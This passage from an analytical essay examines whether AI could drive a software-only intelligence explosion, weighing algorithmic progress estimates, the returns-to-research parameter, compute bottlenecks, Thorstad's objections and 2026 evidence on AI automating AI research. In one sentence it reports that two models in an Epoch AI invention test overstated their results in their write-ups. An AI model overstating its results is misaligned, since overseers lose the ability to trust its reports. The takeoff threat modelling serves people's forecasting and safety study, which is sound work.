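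An independent experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. They used up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching both the methods and the text from 2019 to 2025 versions improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Progress of threefold a year would have produced a 729-fold gain over the same period.

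When Patel and Han changed the text and the recipes one at a time, better text contributed a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. So part of "algorithmic" progress is progress in choosing training text, which Gundlach's experiments did not vary. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. They think the new recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge runs possible, since training otherwise tends to become unstable or run out of memory. Comparisons of small runs can't detect that benefit.

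The Gundlach result also makes any yearly rate harder to interpret, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Its efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% growth looks like steady invention, although it comes only from the added compute.

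### What one small computer could have shown

A patient experimenter with the right idea could have discovered the transformer's advantage on a desktop from 1996, the kind of machine on which Yudkowsky thought a human-level mind might run. At 500 million operations a second, and with enough memory, the desktop could have trained a transformer using $10^{15}$ FLOP, the smallest useful comparison, in 23 days. An equally good LSTM would have taken six months, about eight times as long.

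But the resulting model would not have impressed anyone or suggested that something like GPT-3 was possible. Its loss of 5.3 means a perplexity of about 200, so it would have been very poor at predicting text. Its inventor would have had a better method, but most of the benefit would have gone to whoever later had a large cluster.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they studied might amount to only a 20-fold gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law brings in ten years. That scale is very small by current standards. An RTX 4090 can do that much arithmetic in about two minutes, and in a month it could in principle do over 400 times as much as AlexNet's training took. A hobbyist today can therefore detect gains that were out of reach for one in 1996, but can't use them to match a company that applies the same idea with a million times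 the compute.

This affects the training thresholds in current laws. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that they would fail if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that a cap on the size of training runs may stay effective longer than people had assumed, because many algorithmic improvements help little in training runs below the cap. That is reassuring about ideas like the transformer, but much less so about the undiscovered method Byrnes has in mind, which might need very little compute from the start.

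### Finding ideas through large experiments

Finding a better algorithm can also depend on compute, because people may need large experiments to learn which of many ideas is right, even if that idea would work on a small machine.

Small experiments can rank ideas in the wrong order. If Gundlach's curves for the LSTM and the transformer are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross near $10^{13}$ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be better. This is a rough extrapolation, but Ho and colleagues also cite work in which older designs do better at small scale. Training Nielsen's digit reader took about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, so an experimenter comparing language models at that scale might have rejected the transformer. The image transformer of 2020 likewise performed worse than convolutional networks until Google trained it on far more images.

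Laboratories also often make the opposite mistake of trusting a method because it did well in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory can therefore spend a lot of money on a large run with a worse method.

One remedy is to run each idea at several small sizes and compare the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve this way, and their final experiments took three days on eight chips. So much of the search may need less computing power than a full-sized training run. But the method works only if the slopes stay the same at larger sizes, and nobody can be sure of that without some large runs.

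More compute may also make researchers less dependent on good judgement. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A badly built version might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, not 1,000 times, but people would still notice it immediately. On 1990s computers, the same version might have looked worse than a carefully tuned LSTM. If this is right, growing compute made the transformer easier to find as well as more valuable, and someone would probably have found it soon anyway.

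Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts networks may be among the improvements whose benefit grows with scale, although Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold gain. One study estimates a sevenfold advantage for runs of $10^{22}$ FLOP, and another estimates a twentyfold advantage for runs of $10^{20}$ FLOP. Although their estimates differ, both studies find that the advantage increases with compute.

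### Cheap methods with large effects

Training models to reason is the most obvious counterexample. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used fairly little compute compared with the model's earlier training, yet it greatly improved the model's mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists reasoning training as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some tests. Part of the gain still depends on extra compute after training, because reasoning models do more computing for each answer.

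Reinforcement learning for reasoning took little compute to add, but it worked only on models that were already good. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that it began to work once language models got enough problems right to earn some rewards. A model like GPT-2 would have failed nearly every time and learned nothing. Forethought cites work in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reasoning, so its dependence on scale is likely but unproven.

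Small recent models offer more direct evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of school and professional subjects, so a larger training run can't explain the improvement. Epoch AI derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from such comparisons. This is still compatible with Gundlach's result, because GPT-3's $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP is enough for improvements that need scale to show their full value. The comparison shows rapid progress at a fixed, large amount of compute, but not whether progress would be as rapid on a desktop.

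Some small models also get their abilities from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the larger language model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but someone must first train a model that has it. Counting only a small model's final training run can therefore make copying look like a better algorithm.

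Epoch AI also notes that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than the view that most progress comes from a few algorithms that need ever larger training runs. But the amount of compute companies used for other work also changed. For GPT-5, better methods reduced the need for a bigger final training run, but the experiments that produced those methods may have needed more compute than before.

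## Could software improvements alone cause a fast takeoff?

A company that replaces its researchers with AIs gets far more thinking done but has no more chips than before. Whether this could cause a fast takeoff depends on how much the extra thinking alone speeds up research. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns to additional thinking as an open problem. Since 2023 several groups have built quantitative models. Their numbers are rough, but the models show which assumptions produce or prevent a software-only takeoff.

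### Davidson's model of 2023

Cotra's forecast assumed steady progress in algorithms and hardware. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, let AI speed up both. He kept Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, so better methods only reduce that amount. Progress then depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

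$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by its economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily do all of it. "Readily" means that companies would profit from giving the work to AI and could reorganise to do so within a year, whether or not they actually do. The takeoff that Good and Yudkowsky describe therefore starts at roughly the point where Davidson's ends.

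Tom Davidson guessed that training an AI that can do every job takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The evidence Scott Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten is loose and points in both directions. The brains of more and less able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and those two seem closer in ability than the two AIs Davidson compared, which suggests a larger one.

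If effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson then ran a fuller simulation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes its core as three formulas for the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. With human investment alone, takeoff lasted about 12 years. When AI also did a growing share of the work, it lasted five years under his best-guess inputs. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

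Alexander quotes an example of how AI would speed up its own development. Suppose 20,000 people need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time human-level AI exists, the easy improvements are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work. A company has just spent four months on a training run of $10^{32}$ effective FLOP. With a tenth of the same computers it could run about 100 million AIs, which would finish the next doubling in

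$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 100}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.04 \text{ years},$$

or about two weeks. (The example itself allows a month.) The AIs run on the hardware overhang that a large training run leaves behind. But the example assumes that 100 million researchers can work at once without duplicating each other's work or waiting for experiments.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about 60% that it lasts less than five, even if progress has no sudden jumps. The gradual progress Christiano expects could therefore still be very fast. A longer takeoff can also finish earlier because, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, useful AI arrives sooner and has more time to help. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays its end by three.

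Davidson expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, because automated researchers would multiply the work on software more than tenfold. His 2023 report was mostly about the period before AI reached human level, when spending and chip supply would also be growing.

### Returns to research effort

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company whose AIs do all its research while its stock of chips stays the same. Whether progress accelerates depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software "doubles" when a change helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips, so the term covers more capable AI as well as more efficient AI.

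If $S$ is the level of software and $R$ is cumulative effort, then

$$S \propto R^{\,r}.$$

To double $S$, $R$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. In the simplest case, the time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}.$$

With $r = 2$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones would take less than two and a half years in total. With $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time, and with $r = 0.5$, each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows. Software can't improve without limit, so $r$ must eventually fall below 1 even if it starts above it.

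Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate by Epoch AI for image recognition and adjust it five times:

| Step | $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pre-training count as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
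| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The step from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this doubling, the calculation would end at about 0.6, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. The step from 3 to 1.7 replaces Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured with performance held at AlexNet's level. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

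*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on newer estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges include values well below 1. All three estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly. If some of the best ideas were valuable only because training runs kept getting larger, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, $r$ would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also give reasons why the true value could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.

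### How much faster, and for how long

Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold. Faster thinking adds less than its full factor because compute for experiments stays the same. Extra researchers add less still, since they also duplicate each other's work. One of several methods in the paper puts the immediate gain in the speed of software progress at

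$$30^{0.5} \times 30^{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 5.5 \times 2.8 \approx 15.$$

Five AI researchers answered the same question in interviews. Their direct guesses imply a speed-up of about 10-fold, and their guesses about separate sources of speed-up imply 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8-fold and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs will already have made some of the easy gains.

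They also estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that human learning is far from optimal. This is partly because human lives are short, as Shulman argued, and partly because experts spend only part of their lives studying the relevant subject. In total, they estimate that there is room for 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

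With these inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten in that time. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to o3, a reasoning model released in 2025.

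The middle case involves much less of an explosion than the paper's title suggests. When extra labour has diminishing returns, the change in time per doubling becomes $2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}$. Here $p$ is the exponent that says how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, and their median is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. With $r = 1.2$,

$$2^{\,0.3\,(1/1.2 \,-\, 1)} \approx 0.97,$$

so each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the one before. They also make $r$ fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is 40 doublings away, close to the middle of their range, progress peaks only about 15% faster than it started. Nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, for which much of the evidence is people's guesses. Good's feedback loop matters mainly in the cases where $r$ is well above 1.

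Chan and colleagues calculate a much faster acceleration from a similar $r$. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their result differs mainly because they use estimates in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by $2^{1.4}$, or about 2.6. Davidson and Houlden's median implies a factor of $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.2. A factor of 2.6 is hard to believe, since people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues also leave compute bottlenecks out of this calculation. So even if $r$ is above 1, the speed of a takeoff remains very uncertain.

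A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that readers would take the formal presentation as evidence. The objection is fair, though Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

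### A ceiling on research

Labour could grow enormously once AIs can do research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day:

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 20 \text{ million}$$

These computers could replace that many researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current models and OpenAI stops serving its customers. Compute for experiments would not grow.

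Economists often describe the output of two inputs, here compute $K$ and labour $L$, with a formula like

$$\text{research output} = \left(0.5\,K^{p} + 0.5\,L^{p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

In this formula $p$ measures how easily one input can replace the other, which is different from the $p$ in the doubling formula. Suppose that $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so output is 1 too, and that $K$ stays there. If $p$ is negative, $L^p$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches $0.5^{1/p}$. For $p = -0.5$ this is

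$$0.5^{-2} = 4.$$

Even an infinite number of AI researchers could make research only four times as fast. At $p = -0.2$, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5} = 32$ times. When $p$ is zero, the formula becomes $\sqrt{K \times L}$ and there is no ceiling.

| $p$ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 30 | No ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden assume the last case. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's 2023 model used −0.5 for a closely related purpose, measuring how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest.

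The ceiling limits the speed of research but not the total progress, so research could continue at four times its former speed for years. If half of recent AI progress has come from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, AI would advance by two years' worth of progress each year even with no new chips. But the speed could not keep rising, and it would fall as improvements got harder to find.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute, here 0.5. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, the AI Futures Project asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and they estimated 40%. With $p = -0.5$, the equal-weight formula predicts a 77% slowdown. Matching the researchers' estimate requires a compute weight of only about 0.135, which raises the ceiling from fourfold to about 55-fold. The researchers were guessing, and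 people may underestimate how much they rely on compute, but the difference shows that the fourfold figure means little on its own.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is another way to express $p$:

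$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

There is a ceiling if $\sigma$ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. With a ceiling, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, during which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. In the first version of the model, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute, which gives $\sigma = 2.58$ and no ceiling.

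The second version counts experiments instead of compute. As the largest models grow, a test close to their size takes more compute, so a company can add chips without being able to run more of these tests. This version gives $\sigma = -0.10$. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

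So the same data support opposite answers, depending on whether research needs compute or full-sized experiments. Both estimates are shaky because they rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. The first result also weakens when they calculate the price of compute differently, which lowers $\sigma$ to 0.89, slightly below 1. With equal weights, this puts the ceiling at about 330, which still allows a very large speed-up.

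The second result has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments a company could run constant, and they admit that it could make their estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

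### Replies to the bottleneck objection

The usual reply is that AIs could learn more from each experiment by thinking more and better. They could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them, stop failing runs early, and learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this last skill as a multiplier. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run 1,000 times as many. But one such improvement would only raise the limit on progress. To prevent a bottleneck, AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and the unreliable rankings in small language-model tests suggest that this is difficult.

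More efficient algorithms don't clearly solve the shortage of computing power for experiments either. They let a laboratory run more experiments of a given size, but they also let it train a better model with its largest run, so it has to test new ideas on better models. In a software-only takeoff, the number of full-sized experiments would therefore stay about the same while the number of researchers grew rapidly.

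Another reply is to imagine a laboratory with far fewer researchers who think far more slowly. If its progress would nearly stop, the argument goes, then more and faster researchers should speed it up a great deal. Chan and colleagues use a version of this argument, as do Davidson and Houlden. But progress could nearly stop even if a bottleneck limits the gains from adding labour. A kitchen with one oven produces almost nothing without cooks, but a thousand cooks wouldn't make it produce much more. With $p = -0.5$, cutting labour 900-fold makes research about 240 times slower, while increasing it 900-fold makes research only 3.7 times faster.

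The better replies rely on progress that doesn't need large experiments, such as training models to reason. Post-training also lets a company improve an existing model repeatedly without waiting for a new pre-training run, which can take three months or more. Nobody has measured how much such progress remains, or how long it would continue if the underlying models stayed the same size.

Research can also be slowed by tasks that still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let the same chips do more AI research from gains that let AIs take over tasks only people could do before. The paper assumes that research needs a mixture of tasks that can't easily replace each other, so adding more AIs helps less and less if one essential task still needs a person. It does not model limits on compute, so even a result that favoured a fast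 takeoff wouldn't answer Whitfill and Wu on that issue.

### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not justified. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first no matter how good the fisherman is. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The chip industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up Moore's law.

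Thorstad is right that returns diminish, but $r$ already takes this into account. The question is whether they diminish faster than the AI workforce grows. His own example of Moore's law shows the difference. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings:

$$r \approx \frac{21.5}{4.2} \approx 5$$

By this measure, returns fell throughout but stayed far above the level needed for an explosion. The figure includes spending on equipment as well as people, so it overstates what extra labour alone could have achieved. Returns in drug research were much worse. But diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, and the argument depends on how quickly they set in.

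Thorstad's point about how long growth lasts is harder to answer. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. It fitted the past well, but growth slowed. Thorstad makes the same complaint about Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing's ability to design machines with an average person's. Even if that example is right, it shows high returns at one early moment, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Davidson and Houlden accept that growth must slow and build this into their model, but their estimate of how far software can improve is largely guesswork.

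He also warns about bottlenecks inside a program. If nine-tenths of its work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a similar reason to expect growth spurts. AI might rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already reaches half the chips' possible speed, perfecting it only doubles the speed, and further progress requires improving something harder.

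Finally, Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold. It is a weaker objection to Davidson and Houlden's argument, which measures progress against past generations of models. Three years' worth of progress in a few months would be dramatic even if nobody could measure the increase in intelligence.

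### AI research by AI in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Using Epoch AI's index of model ability, the paper estimates that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Below the 15% threshold, AI still speeds up research, but progress can't keep accelerating unless companies add people or compute. The calculation relies on those reports, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

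In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised it, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate. The figure measures who leads the work rather than how fast the work goes. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the company would have worked

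$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AIs also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller, because people have to check the results. The speed of the rise matters more than the level. At 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold gain.

Code writing has changed even faster. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic's daily code output per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If writing code had been the main limit on research, Anthropic's progress should have sped up by roughly that factor, and nothing suggests that it did. This fits the view that experiments, human decisions or both now limit research, though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

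Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. Although the test covers a single invention and is therefore weak evidence about the average research project, it measures the ability that a software-only takeoff would need most.

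However, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, and can sometimes predict better than people which research ideas will work. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete projects that take a person several months. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

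Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from evidence like this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the AI Futures Project's contributors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts are judgements based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Predicting a takeoff from that estimate depends on the same uncertain quantities as Davidson and Houlden's model. Their model gave only about a 20% chance of a software takeoff faster than the central case in *AI 2027*, in which about six years of progress happens in eight months.

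Ege Erdil, whose group corrected the Chinchilla formula, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation covers far more than AI research, so that date isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software-only explosion was unlikely to improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, that is about two years of ordinary progress.
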